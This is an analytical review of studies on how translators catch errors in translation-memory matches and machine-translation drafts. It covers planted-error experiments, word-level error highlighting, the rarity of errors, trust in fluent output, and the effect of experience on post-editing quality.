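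The test had 14 sentences: five exact matches with wrong translations, four exact matches with correct ones, three fuzzy matches that needed a change, and two new sentences. Nobody had a time limit. The students were taking a master's degree in London and produced 60 usable translations. The professionals were 30 translators in Saudi Arabia who had learned to use a translation memory only the day before. They worked in pairs and produced 15 translations.

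| | Students (60 translations) | Professionals (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong exact matches corrected | 60% | 40% |
| Fuzzy matches corrected | 53% | 76% |
| Correct exact matches changed | 28% | 3% |

### Why the professionals missed more wrong exact matches

The two groups differed in too many ways for the first row of the table to show that experience makes translators careless. All the professionals translated into Arabic, while the students translated into 13 other languages, with about half of the students translating into Simplified Chinese. The groups were not clearly separated by experience either, since some of the students had already worked as translators and a few had used translation memories before, in one case for ten years.

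The groups also used different software. The students' program made them confirm each segment before moving to the next, while the professionals' program let them skip ahead, and several left segments unconfirmed. Skipping a segment leaves its suggestion unchanged, so this difference alone could have lowered the professionals' score.

Most importantly, the professionals had little reason to try. They told Ford that this was only training and that "it doesn't matter whether we do a good job or not". Three of the 15 pairs left the new sentences untranslated, which trust in a suggestion cannot explain. Some professionals said they had noticed the wrong exact matches and left them, but Ford could not tell whether this was true or an attempt to save face. Planting errors in ordinary paid work would avoid the problem of low motivation.

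Low effort may not be the whole explanation, however. In a 2007 pilot study, Carlota Ribas López gave a translation memory with planted errors to four professionals, each with more than three years' experience. They too left errors in it, although she had told them that the memory would be used for later work. Four people are too few to estimate how often professionals miss such errors, but evidently some do even when they have a reason to be careful.

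The professionals worked in pairs, which should have helped because either partner could spot an error, unless each left the checking to the other. Their 40% correction rate may therefore be higher than a professional working alone would have achieved.

The third row of the table complicates the comparison further, because the students may have corrected more errors partly by rewriting more of everything. They changed wrong exact matches about twice as often as correct ones, while the professionals changed wrong matches about 13 times as often as correct ones. Ford found that the students' changes to correct sentences were generally improvements, but those changes were not error detection. A test that counted only corrected errors would have missed this difference, which is a reason to include correct sentences as well as planted errors.

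### What translators do with the word "exact"

Comparing the two match types within the professional group is more informative than comparing professionals with students, because the same people worked on both types with the same software and lack of motivation. If Ford's percentages are shares of all the sentences, the pairs corrected 34 of 45 fuzzy matches but only 30 of 75 wrong exact matches. The software marks fuzzy matches as needing changes and shows which words differ, but it shows no difference for exact matches.

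That explanation is plausible, but the students did slightly better on exact matches than on fuzzy ones. The test had only five wrong exact matches and three fuzzy ones, so the particular sentences could also explain part of the gap. Ford considered the sample too small for statistical conclusions.

Interviews with other translators support the explanation. Teixeira (2014), in *Perceived vs. measured performance in the post-editing of suggestions*, studied ten professionals at a translation company in Barcelona. One of them said of exact matches that "when you go fast, you don't even look at it". Another said that with a fuzzy match "you didn't even need to read the sentence", because the software highlighted the word to change. A third said they looked at machine translations with more "respect" than at fuzzy matches, which a human translator had checked. These translators read more or less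 closely depending on where a suggestion came from.

Their habits did not obviously harm their work. Each translator did one text with labels showing the type of suggestion and another without. Two reviewers scored the translations, giving serious errors double weight, and their scores average 3.4 errors per 100 words with labels and 3.5 without. But Teixeira used a real memory from the company's work and planted no errors in it. Skipping exact matches does little harm if nearly all of them are correct, but it becomes dangerous when the memory is faulty, as in Ford's test. The two conditions also differed in more than the labels, since the unlabelled text came with the suggestions already in place, while translators had to insert the labelled ones themselves.

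Teixeira's thesis, *The impact of metadata on translator performance*, reports that labels changed how long translators took and how much they typed, and that the effects differed for exact matches, fuzzy matches and machine translations.

Translators can trust a stored sentence too much even without a label. Zampieri and Vela describe a 2009 experiment by Ana Guerberof in which eight translators made more errors with close fuzzy matches than with machine translations. Guerberof had not told them which was which. One possible reason is that a person wrote the stored sentences, so they read well even when they did not fit the new source. The machine translations of 2009 were clumsier, which may have prompted translators to check them again.

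An experimenter could isolate the effect of the label by showing the same wrong translation to some translators as an exact match and to others with no label. If the label does make translators miss more errors, rewording it could be a simple remedy. "Exact" and "100%" describe only the source text, though they sound like judgements of the translation. "Same source sentence" would be more accurate, just as "exists in LCSH" is more accurate than a tick beside a subject heading.

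### Highlighting likely errors in machine translations

A translation memory can highlight differences because it has two source sentences to compare. Machine translation has no stored sentence for comparison, so the software has to predict which words are wrong, a task called word-level quality estimation. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such predictions help professional translators.

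Twenty-four translators post-edited about 6,800 words of English social media posts and medical abstracts, half of them into Italian and half into Dutch. The researchers first measured how fast they worked. They then assigned one fast, one average and one slow translator in each language to each of four conditions:

- no highlights
- highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed
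- highlights from a separate model trained on errors that people had marked
- highlights on words about which the translation model itself was uncertain

The researchers also planted 13 critical errors in the drafts. They removed a negation, swapped numbers, altered acronyms and replaced a medical term with a wrong one. Afterwards, other translators marked the remaining errors in a random sample of 148 segments. The last two rows of the table give the average number of major errors per translator in that sample.

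| | No highlights | Earlier translators' changes | Separate model | Model's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors highlighted | None | 65% | 62% | 100% |
| Planted errors corrected | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Major errors left, Italian (55 in draft) | 19 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
| Major errors left, Dutch (39 in draft) | 24 | 32 | 30 | 18 |

Sarti and colleagues report that translators with highlights edited 16–20% more of the critical errors. The breakdown by error shows that these are percentage points. Six translators worked in each condition, so there were 78 chances per condition to correct a planted error. Translators without highlights corrected about 34, and those with highlights corrected between 47 and 49, which is roughly 40% more.

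Much of the gain came from one document that contained three of the planted errors, all wrong acronyms. None of the six translators without highlights corrected any of them. Excluding these three errors, the detection rate is 57% without highlights and 65–70% with them. The highlights may have been most useful for errors that a translator would not think to look up.

Highlights also had little effect on whether translators caught a missing "no", the type of error that matters most in a safety manual. When the researchers removed the "no" from a sentence about finding no significant differences, three of six translators restored it without highlights. In the uncertainty condition, where the sentence was highlighted in both languages, two of six did. These numbers are too small to show that highlights made translators less likely to catch the error. An omission may be harder to mark helpfully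 than a wrong word, because the software can only highlight words that are there.

Even when the software highlighted every planted error, translators left 40% of them uncorrected. The highlights were probably too common to be a strong warning, since someone who finds that most of them mark nothing wrong has good reason to pay less attention to them. In the uncertainty condition, highlights covered 16% of the Italian text and 20% of the Dutch, and translators changed only a quarter of the highlighted characters in Italian and a fifth in Dutch.

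The results for major errors are much less encouraging than those for planted errors. Highlights based on earlier translators' changes worked very well in Italian but not in Dutch, and the opposite was true of the uncertainty highlights. In both languages, more errors remained when translators saw the separate model's highlights. Three translators per condition and language are too few to separate the effect of highlights from differences between individuals. Among the Dutch translators without highlights, for instance, one edited 32% of the characters in the social media posts and another edited 7%. The planted errors are a more reliable measure because everyone agrees that they are errors, but there were only 13.

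The 44% and Ford's 40% and 60% don't establish a trend between 2016 and 2025, because the errors, languages and texts were all different. For example, a removed "not" in a 14-sentence exercise may be easier to notice than a wrong acronym in a medical abstract.

### What translators believed about their own work

After the experiment, most of the translators in Sarti and colleagues' study said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several called the highlights a distraction. One editor, whose highlights were based on earlier translators' changes, was an exception and said they made the work faster and easier.

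These opinions don't fit the results on the planted errors. Translators couldn't know what they would have missed without the highlights, so they probably couldn't have answered the question from memory. But they may have been partly right. The different sets of highlights overlapped by only 15–39%, yet translators in different conditions agreed on 73% of the characters they edited, so most of their editing seems to have been independent of the highlights. The results for major errors don't show a consistent benefit either.

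Teixeira found the opposite mistake in Barcelona, where nearly all of the translators believed they had made the fewest errors when they could see the labels, although their scores were almost the same without them. Most said they preferred the labelled version because they were used to it, and some also said it made them feel more confident. Familiarity may have made their work seem more accurate than it was.

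Translators thus underrated one aid and overrated another. A satisfaction survey doesn't measure whether a new tool helps reviewers find errors, and a company that used one for that purpose could underestimate or overestimate the tool's benefit. The survey can still show whether people find the tool distracting, which matters because a distracting tool may tire them or lead them to turn it off.

Sarti and colleagues also found no clear relationship between translators' speed and how much they improved the text, so the fast translators were not simply neglecting errors.

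### Errors outside the highlights

Highlights can draw a reviewer's attention to the words they mark. If this makes reviewers miss more errors, those errors should be in the unmarked text. Sarti and colleagues looked for such effects by comparing translators who saw highlights with translators who worked on the same passages without them.

In the Dutch social media posts, translators with highlights edited 7–11% of the characters outside the highlights, while those without highlights edited 15–17% of the same characters. This would be expected if highlights drew attention away from the rest of the text. In Italian, however, translators with highlights edited 13–18% of the unmarked characters, compared with 4–7% for those without. The translators with highlights seem to have taken them as a sign that the draft was poor and edited more throughout. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural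 factors may have played a part, but each condition had only three translators per language, so personal habits could also explain the difference.

Fewer edits outside the highlights do not necessarily mean more missed errors, because some of the edits may have been unnecessary. The planted errors test this more directly, though on a very small sample. The separate model failed to highlight three of the 13 in either language. Translators using its highlights corrected about as many of these three as translators with no highlights did. But one of the three was an addition to the text, which all six translators without highlights corrected and only three of the six using the separate model's highlights did. That fits the idea that people overlook what the software does not mark, but a difference of this size on one error could easily be chance.

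A nearby highlight may, however, help translators catch an unmarked error. One segment in the acronym document had two wrong acronyms. The highlights based on earlier translators' changes marked only one of them, and only in Dutch. Even so, translators in that condition corrected each acronym 58% of the time. A highlight may lead translators to check the rest of the sentence.

A higher overall detection rate can hide a drop in detection of the errors that software fails to highlight. Suppose a draft has 100 errors and the software highlights 60 of them. Without highlights, a translator corrects half of each group, or 50 errors. With highlights, the translator corrects 45 of the 60 highlighted errors but only 10 of the other 40. The total rises to 55, but the translator now misses 30 of the errors that the software also missed, compared with 20 before.

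Whether this is a good exchange depends on which errors the software fails to mark. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026), a paper on using language models to find critical translation errors, warns that existing quality scores reflect fluency and general accuracy but are poor at detecting distortions that change the facts. If highlights have the same weakness, they could direct translators towards awkward phrases and away from fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. The paper recommends keeping people in the process and reporting the software's confidence accurately, but lists automation bias as a remaining risk.

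Critical errors also become harder to study as machine translation improves. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023), which tests another form of highlighting with bilingual crowd workers, notes that such errors are rare in good systems and that people may miss them when reading quickly. Researchers therefore have to plant errors, which may make the highlights look better than they are. In Sarti and colleagues' experiment, the uncertainty method highlighted all 13 planted errors. But the model had not chosen those words, so its uncertainty about them is not surprising. The same method may not highlight errors that a model makes itself with high confidence.

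The standard for judging highlights is also uncertain. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, compared 14 methods of marking errors across 12 translation directions, using labels from several people. They found that evaluations based on one person's labels were unreliable because people disagreed about what counted as an error. A better test of the harm from highlighting would use real mistakes by translation systems, confirmed by several translators. The experimenter would highlight each mistake for a random half of the reviewers and leave it unmarked for the rest, while a third group saw no highlights. Comparing how often reviewers caught the unmarked mistakes with how often the third group caught the same ones would show whether highlights elsewhere in the text make people miss them.

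## The same text with an older and a newer translation system

The experiments with planted errors each tested translators on one set of drafts, so they can't show how error detection changes when the machine improves. Yamada came closer to testing this by running the same exercise twice. In a 2014 study, Japanese students corrected a Google translation of a short English text. Google introduced a new kind of system in 2016, and the following year similar students corrected its translation of the same text. The later students' final versions had fewer than half as many major errors, but these students corrected a smaller share of the errors in their draft.

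### Two groups of students and one text about Steve Jobs

The text was a 486-word Wikipedia extract about Steve Jobs. The 2014 draft came from a statistical system, which builds a translation from phrases in earlier translations. The 2017 draft came from a neural system, which uses a trained network to translate whole sentences and usually produces more fluent text. The students had a week to do the editing at home as part of an exam, and Yamada counted how many of the major errors they corrected.

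| | Statistical system, 2014 | Neural system, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 43 | 28 |
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Minor errors in the draft | 12 | 17 |
| Major errors corrected (average) | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Detection rate | 77.7% | 68% |
| Lowest and highest student | 41% and 93% | 40% and 90% |
| Major errors left (average) | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Effort, if translating from scratch is 100 | 75 | 79 |

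The students changed significantly less of the neural draft than of the older system's, but their ratings of the effort involved did not differ significantly. They seem to have put about as much effort into far fewer corrections.

The drop in the detection rate is less certain than the drop in remaining errors. Yamada calls the newer rate poorer in the abstract but says in the conclusion that the difference was not significant. The neural draft had only ten major errors, so each accounts for ten percentage points of the detection rate, and a single mistranslation that nobody corrected could explain the whole gap. Both groups were English majors taking a practical translation course, with only two or three classes on post-editing, and the two groups came from different universities. Professional translators might have done better on both drafts, and a different text might have given a different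 result.

### When the easy errors disappear

The simplest explanation is that the newer system stopped making the errors that students found easy to spot. The statistical draft had many untranslated words, wrong particles and faulty sentence structures, which a native speaker of Japanese can see without checking the English. The types of error in the neural draft were much more like those in the students' own translations, where mistakes in meaning were the most common.

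As in the earlier example of the manuals, a change in the mix of easy and hard errors could explain the result even if the two groups were equally good at finding each kind. Suppose students correct 90% of easy errors and 55% of hard ones. If the statistical draft had 20 easy errors and 11 hard ones, they would correct 18 and about 6, or 78% of the total. If the neural draft had 4 easy errors and 6 hard ones, they would correct between 3 and 4 of each, or 69%. About 7 and 3 errors would be left, which also matches what Yamada found. These numbers were chosen to fit, and others would fit too, so they show only that a change in the mix is enough to produce the result.

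Yamada divided the text into 26 segments, and the same two caused the most trouble with both systems. In the neural version, those two contained just over half of all the errors that students left in. Two other segments that had been difficult in 2014 were no longer a problem in 2017.

In one segment, the English says that Jobs "was credited" in *Toy Story* as an executive producer, but the draft said he "became a member". Some students changed this to "invested money", which is also wrong. They had noticed a problem but did not know enough English to solve it. The other segment says that Gil Amelio of Apple "turned to" the company NeXT, meaning for help, but the draft said he had moved there. The Japanese sounded natural, and most students left it alone. A low detection rate can therefore partly reflect errors that reviewers noticed but could not fix, and that more careful reading would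 not have helped them fix.

Comparin and Mendes (2017), in *Using error annotation to evaluate machine translation and human post-editing*, studied English travel descriptions and customer service emails that the company Unbabel translated into Italian with Google's system and then passed to an online community of translators to edit. An annotator marked 1,104 errors in the drafts and 170 after the first round of editing, a reduction of 85%. Fluency errors, which make the Italian ungrammatical or hard to read, fell by 90%. Accuracy errors, which change the meaning, fell by 77%. Editors removed nearly all the word order errors but left more than a fifth of the wrongly chosen words.

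If a better system had eliminated all the fluency errors and left the accuracy errors as they were, the same editors would have removed only 77% of the errors in their drafts, and would have appeared less effective even though their editing had not changed.

These percentages are net reductions, not detection rates. Comparin and Mendes compared error totals before and after editing without tracking each error, so any errors the editors added would make their detection look worse. The annotator could also mark only one error on each word or phrase, so correcting a serious error could expose a smaller one. This may be why terminology errors rose from 0 to 14 after editing. Yamada treats the 85% as a professional standard that the students failed to meet, but that figure comes from one community's first edit of one set of texts.

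A comparison of three neural systems also suggests that the kind of error matters, not just the number. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had people correct French translations of research abstracts on natural language processing. DeepL produced the best drafts, but Systran's drafts were the best after correction, with an average quality score of 89.7 out of 100, compared with 84.5 for DeepL's. About a tenth of Systran's errors affected the content, compared with about a quarter of DeepL's. Most of Systran's errors were in wording and terminology, which the reviewers may have found easier to correct. The comparison covers only 24 abstracts, so the ranking could easily change with more.

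How hard an error is to correct also depends on the reviewer. In the same study, specialists in the field, who were encouraged to work on their own papers, corrected 255 of 353 machine errors, or 72%. A group of translators, linguists and translation students corrected 194 of 358, or 54%. The specialists presumably recognised wrong terms that looked plausible to the others. An agency therefore can't use a single classification of easy and hard errors for all its staff.

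### When errors become rare

Another possible explanation is that people are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people searching images. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people in a laboratory missed a larger share of targets when targets seldom appeared. This happens even when people can look at each image for as long as they like. They become less willing to call a doubtful object a target, and they stop searching sooner.

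Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload. With these included, about 1 case in 100 had cancer. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 added cases in one session, knowing it was a study. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. In the session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

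The cancers were the same, so a change in their mix cannot explain this difference. Other things besides rarity also changed, however. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and this would have reduced misses there. But calling a healthy patient back has consequences only in the clinic, so the radiologists may have been more willing to report doubtful cases in the study session. They did raise more false alarms there (27% compared with 20%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

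People may miss very rare targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a game in which players scan baggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so their appearance could explain some of the gap. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

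People's judgements may depend on what they expect to find as well as on what is in front of them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked 290 users of a medical labelling app to pick out cancerous blood cells, which appeared in one fifth of the images to be labelled. The app also showed users feedback images, for which it told them the right answer. When one fifth of the feedback images were cancerous too, individual users missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells among the images to be labelled. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The experiment does not completely separate the effect of expectation from that of frequency, because feedback images made up a third of what users saw, so using more cancerous ones raised the overall share of cancerous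 cells from 20% to 30%.

Rarity probably had little to do with Yamada's result. The neural draft had ten major errors in 26 segments (about one every 49 words), far more than one in a hundred. Even moderate rarity can have an effect, since Epping and colleagues report that students missed more cancerous cells when these made up 25% of the images than when they made up 50%. But those students knew the percentage in advance, while Yamada's students had to form an impression of the draft as they worked, and 26 segments gave them little time to get used to finding nothing wrong.

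The effect could be much stronger for someone who reviews a good system's translations all day and finds one serious error a week. It may still be weaker than in radiology, because a translator reads every sentence and can return to a doubtful one. No search experiment gives a percentage that applies to translation.

### Fluent text and trust

A fluent mistranslation is harder to notice because nothing in the sentence looks wrong. This effect is part of the change in the mix of errors. Fluency may also change the reviewer's behaviour, by leading them to trust the machine and check everything less closely, so that they miss errors they would have caught in a clumsier draft.

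Yamada's results do not show that the students trusted the neural system more. They left the natural-sounding sentence about Amelio unchanged, but they may have misunderstood "turned to". They also reported about as much effort as the earlier group, although the draft had fewer major errors. If they had stopped checking carefully, their effort should have gone down, though effort ratings are a crude measure.

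Language models make the question more pressing because their translations are usually very fluent. *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026) reports on 20 Spanish-speaking students who used ChatGPT to translate a 127-word German news item about inflation and then had 45 minutes to correct the result. The drafts contained 67 recorded errors. The students corrected 37 of these (55%), left 23 and replaced 7 with different errors. They also introduced 28 errors by changing correct text. The final texts had 23 + 7 + 28 = 58 errors, only 9 fewer than the drafts.

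Mihalache and Varela Salinas conclude that students tend to trust fluent output even when it contains subtle distortions. The students' handling of wrong tenses fits this conclusion, since they kept nine and corrected three. They were native speakers of Spanish, so weak Spanish is unlikely to be the reason. But trust doesn't explain the 65 changes they made to text that was already acceptable, of which 28 introduced errors and 37 made no real difference. The students, whose German was fairly weak, may have struggled mainly to tell which parts needed correction.

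The 55% is also less reliable than it looks, because all the recorded errors and changes came from 12 of the 20 students. Mihalache and Varela Salinas report that the other eight left no errors and made only necessary corrections, but the data include none of those corrections. The eight students' drafts came from the same model and prompt, so they probably contained errors too. If these drafts had as many errors each as the others, about 45 errors are missing from the count. The detection rate for the whole class would be 73% if the eight students corrected all of them and 33% if they corrected none.

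Only Yamada kept the text the same while changing the system, so the correction rates in these studies can't be read as a trend from older systems to newer ones. The students in the ChatGPT study corrected a smaller share of errors than Yamada's students, but they worked under time pressure, with different languages and a different kind of text.

### The experiment that would separate the explanations

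To find out why detection falls, an experimenter could put the same errors into drafts of different overall quality. Ten mistranslations, such as a missing "not", would appear in three versions of a manual:

- a fluent version with no other errors
- a fluent version with thirty more errors, such as wrong names and numbers
- a clumsy version with no other errors

Comparable translators would each correct one version, and the experimenter would count only how many of the ten shared errors they caught. If translators caught these equally often in all three versions, a change in the mix of errors would be the most likely explanation for falling detection rates. Better detection in the version with thirty more errors would suggest that people miss more errors when errors are rare, and better detection in the clumsy version would suggest that fluent text makes people less watchful. The test would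 not fully separate rarity from trust, because finding many errors also gives translators a reason to distrust the machine. It would need at least 29 translators for each version to detect a drop from 80% to 70%.

Reviewers might also be worse at detecting errors in the version that has many. *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact* (2017) cites a 1996 study in which students revising a text with many grammatical errors concentrated on the grammar and ignored larger problems. A cleaner draft could therefore make errors of meaning easier to notice, which would partly offset any effect of errors being rarer or the system being more trusted.

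Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on translation. The mammography study is among the closest, since it used the same cancers in two settings. Yamada's records could provide a partial answer if the two systems mistranslated some of the same phrases in the same way. If the 2017 students corrected those errors as often as the 2014 students did, their lower overall correction rate would probably be due to the mix of errors. Yamada reports which segments were hardest for both groups, but not how often each group corrected the same errors.

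### A better text with less help from the reviewer

The corrected neural text had about 28 fewer major errors than the uncorrected statistical draft. The better system accounts for 21 of these and the students for about 7, whereas the students in 2014 had removed 24. The final text was better, but review accounted for less of the reduction in errors. The 2014 group also made about three and a half times as many corrections for similar effort. A company could reasonably take this drop in productivity as a reason to spend less on review.

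This does no harm if the remaining errors are fewer and no more serious than before. A reader of a translated encyclopedia article is better off with three major errors than with seven, whether a person or the system removed the other four. It can do harm when a few errors are far more damaging than the rest and the new system has not made them less common.

Suppose an older system makes 1,000 errors in a year's medicine leaflets, and 20 of them could injure a patient. Reviewers catch 75% of the dangerous errors and 80% of the others, so 5 dangerous errors and 196 others remain. A newer system makes only 200 errors, but 20 are still dangerous. If only the mix of errors has changed, reviewers will catch 75% of the dangerous ones, and 5 will remain. But if reviewers have become less alert because errors are rarer or because they trust the system more, they may catch only 50% of the dangerous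 errors and 70% of the others. Then 10 dangerous errors and 54 others will remain.

In that last case, total errors have fallen from 201 to 64, but dangerous ones have doubled. An audit that counted every error equally would show a large improvement. Even an audit that counted dangerous errors separately could miss the change, because a sample of the year's leaflets might contain only one or two dangerous errors.

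## What years of post-editing do to translators

Yamada tested different students on drafts from two systems, so the results can't show how translators change over time. That requires keeping the draft the same and testing the same people again later. One recent study did this with trainees, who left slightly fewer errors at the end of their degree than at the start. Studies of working translators compare people with more and less experience, and their results conflict. Nobody seems to have followed professionals for years to see whether post-editing makes them lose the ability to translate unaided.

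### The same students, 18 months apart

*A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) reports on a study of master's students at the University of Szeged in Hungary between 2020 and 2024. Three successive intakes did a task in their first autumn and repeated it about 18 months later, at the end of the degree. Some students translated a 127-word English abstract on bilingualism into Hungarian from scratch. Others had to post-edit a 2020 machine translation of it to publishable quality. Ten students translated both times and 13 post-edited both times. Lesznyák excluded four others from the comparison because they had switched tasks.

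Two raters counted the errors in each finished text. The table gives the averages.

| Errors per text | Translated, start | Translated, end | Post-edited, start | Post-edited, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Fluency | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Style | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Terminology | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Total | 25.4 | 23.2 | 21.1 | 19.1 |

The post-editors' total fell by 2.0 errors, 1.6 of them fluency errors. Since the draft had not changed, the students must have corrected more of its errors or added fewer of their own. The counts include only the errors that remained, so they can't be used to tell which happened or to calculate a detection rate. The students' average time fell from 40 minutes to 36, so they did not improve by working more slowly.

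Fluency errors fell by 38%, but accuracy errors fell by only 10%, a drop that could easily be chance. So the students got better mainly at fixing errors that a reader can spot from the Hungarian alone. Newer systems make fewer errors of that kind, so this improvement is less useful than it would once have been.

Only the post-editors' error total fell by a statistically significant amount, so Lesznyák considers their improvement more pronounced than the translators'. But the translators' total fell slightly more, by 2.25 errors, and both falls are about 9%. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the groups. The machine draft made a bigger difference than the training. Students who translated from scratch at the end of the degree still made more errors than post-editors had at the beginning.

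The two groups took the same degree, with ordinary translation training and no specific training in post-editing. The researchers gave them different tasks only on the two test days. The study therefore suggests that learning to translate makes people slightly better at correcting machine drafts, but it can't show what years of post-editing would do. Lesznyák also had no comparison group of English students outside the translation programme, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing more English.

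The rise in the post-editors' terminology errors was statistically significant. Lesznyák suggests that the students relied on poor online dictionaries and that nobody had warned them how unreliable machine translation can be with specialist terms. The students who translated from scratch also made more terminology errors at the end, though not significantly more, so the machine draft is unlikely to be the whole cause. The raters also often disagreed about what counted as a terminology error. Lesznyák ran five tests on each group, so a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.01 for each result. None of the post-editors' changes, including the fall in their error total, meets that standard.

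### 90 million words without an error count

*Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) used far more data. The translation company TranslateMedia provided records of 879 freelance linguists working in 11 language pairs from January 2019 to June 2021. They had translated 66 million words with a translation memory but no machine translation, and post-edited almost 24 million. A second linguist revised every text.

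Post-editing was 66% faster than translation on average, but the gain varied widely. From English to French, post-editors worked 130% faster than translators, while from English to Swedish they worked 7% slower. The middle half of post-editing jobs ranged from 530 to 1,440 words an hour, compared with 330 to 820 for translation. Post-editing from English to Polish averaged 18% faster, but only because of a small number of extremely fast jobs, at least one of which was a recording error. In the other 89% of jobs, post-editing was 4% slower.

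These speeds leave out some of the time spent checking. The software stopped counting when a linguist did nothing in the program for more than two minutes. A linguist who spent ten minutes looking up a doubtful term could therefore have the same recorded speed as one who accepted the machine's term without checking it.

The records contain little information about errors. Revisers worked 38% faster on post-edited texts than on translated ones, although the company expected the same quality from both. Terribile suggests that revisers may have regarded post-editing as inferior work and checked it less carefully, or that the post-edited texts may have been better when they arrived. More errors would reach the client in the first case, and probably fewer in the second. The records include how many characters each reviser changed, but a reviser could have changed few because the text was good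 or because the check was careless. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of the finished texts.

Terribile analysed the two and a half years as a whole and did not track individual linguists over time. Even if a linguist had become faster, the change would be hard to interpret, because the company's translation system also changed as it learned from the corrections.

### Professionals with more and less experience

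Guerberof Arenas, in *Productivity and quality in the post-editing of outputs*, did count errors. In this pilot study, mentioned earlier, eight professionals made more errors with fuzzy matches than with machine translations. Four of them had more experience of software translation, its tools, the subject and post-editing. These four worked through the machine-translated segments at 16 words a minute, compared with 12 for the other four. They also left more errors in those segments, an average of 5.0 against 3.5, but the two groups' totals for the whole text were almost the same (16.25 and 15.25). Guerberof Arenas concluded that technical experience affected productivity but not quality, and suggested that experienced post-editors may get so used to machine errors that they stop seeing them.

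The types of error that remained do not support that suggestion well. The machine-translated segments contained 27 errors, 25 of them in language, such as wrong word order. The eight translators together had 200 chances to leave one of these in, but their finished texts contained only 8 language errors. Most of the 34 errors that remained were in accuracy or terminology. Guerberof Arenas had found no accuracy errors in the draft and only two in terminology, so either the translators introduced many of these errors or the first count missed them. If familiarity had made the experienced translators overlook the machine's typical mistakes, more language errors should have remained.

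Guerberof Arenas repeated the experiment in a 2012 thesis of the same title, with 24 professional translators and three reviewers. Experience and training seemed to affect both speed and quality, so the pilot's small size may explain its finding that experience does not affect quality. Translators also differed greatly from one another. The reviewers marked 44 errors for one and 167 for another, though both worked fairly fast. Speed had no significant relationship with errors, and the fastest translator had 157 while the slowest had 140.

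*The Role of Professional Experience in Post-Editing*, a chapter on the same 24 people, sorts them into four groups by experience. The last column of the table is calculated from the group averages.

| Group | Words a minute from scratch | Words a minute with a machine draft | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most experienced, all did post-editing | 13.2 | 21.1 | 60% |
| Experienced, but for fewer years | 13.6 | 24.9 | 83% |
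| Experienced translators with little or no post-editing | 9.4 | 17.9 | 91% |
| Two translators under 25 | 16.2 | 30.2 | 86% |

The translators who had hardly ever post-edited were the slowest both with and without a machine draft. Relative to their own speed without a draft, they gained at least as much from it as anyone else, so previous post-editing experience doesn't seem to have been necessary for working faster with one.

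Hardly any of the 24 translators had post-edited full time, so these findings don't show what full-time post-editing does. For 22 of them, post-editing had made up no more than a quarter of their work over the previous three years. Someone who spends most of the week translating from scratch has little opportunity to lose that skill.

Experience may also affect over-editing, though not consistently. Guerberof Arenas describes a 2010 pilot by De Almeida and O'Brien in which the most experienced of six professionals worked fastest but made the most changes based on personal taste. In another study from that year, Depraetere found that ten trainees seldom rewrote sentences whose meaning was clear, but left errors they should have corrected. With translation memories, however, Ford found that students changed far more correct sentences than professionals did.

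### Experience with the tool, the language or the subject

Ten years' experience can mean practice with a program, practice translating between two languages, or knowledge of a subject. Guerberof Arenas's groups combine all three. As the Szeged students improved at language and translation, the additional errors they removed were mainly fluency errors. The best evidence on subject knowledge comes from Minder and colleagues' study, in which specialists in natural language processing corrected 72% of the machine's errors in research abstracts, while translators and linguists corrected 54%.

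Almost the whole difference came from machine errors that were left unchanged, 131 by the translators and 68 by the specialists. The two groups made similar numbers of failed corrections (33 and 30). This suggests that the translators' main difficulty was recognising errors rather than rewriting sentences. After editing, the translators' texts averaged 2.6 terminology errors each and the specialists' averaged 1.6.

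Subject knowledge had drawbacks. The specialists introduced 33 errors into correct text, compared with 26 for the translators, and made twice as many harmless but unnecessary changes. A larger share of the errors in their finished texts affected the content, for example by omitting something from the English. Their texts still had fewer errors overall, 131 compared with 190.

The comparison was uneven, however, with 16 specialists but only four people in the other group, which included students and lecturers as well as translators. The specialists were also encouraged to edit abstracts of their own papers. An author knows what the abstract should say and can spot a wrong claim without checking the English, so the specialists' advantage may have come partly from knowing the paper rather than the field. A fairer test would give them other people's abstracts on the same subject.

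Subject knowledge would be expected to help most with terminology, since a wrong term can still fit the sentence. At the end of the degree, terminology was the only type of error on which the Szeged post-editors did no better than students translating from scratch. Looking terms up may matter as much as knowing the subject. In Guerberof Arenas's pilot, the finished texts had 9 terminology errors in the machine-translated segments and 2 in the segments that people translated from scratch. One explanation is that someone translating from scratch has to find a term, while a post-editor can keep the one already there.

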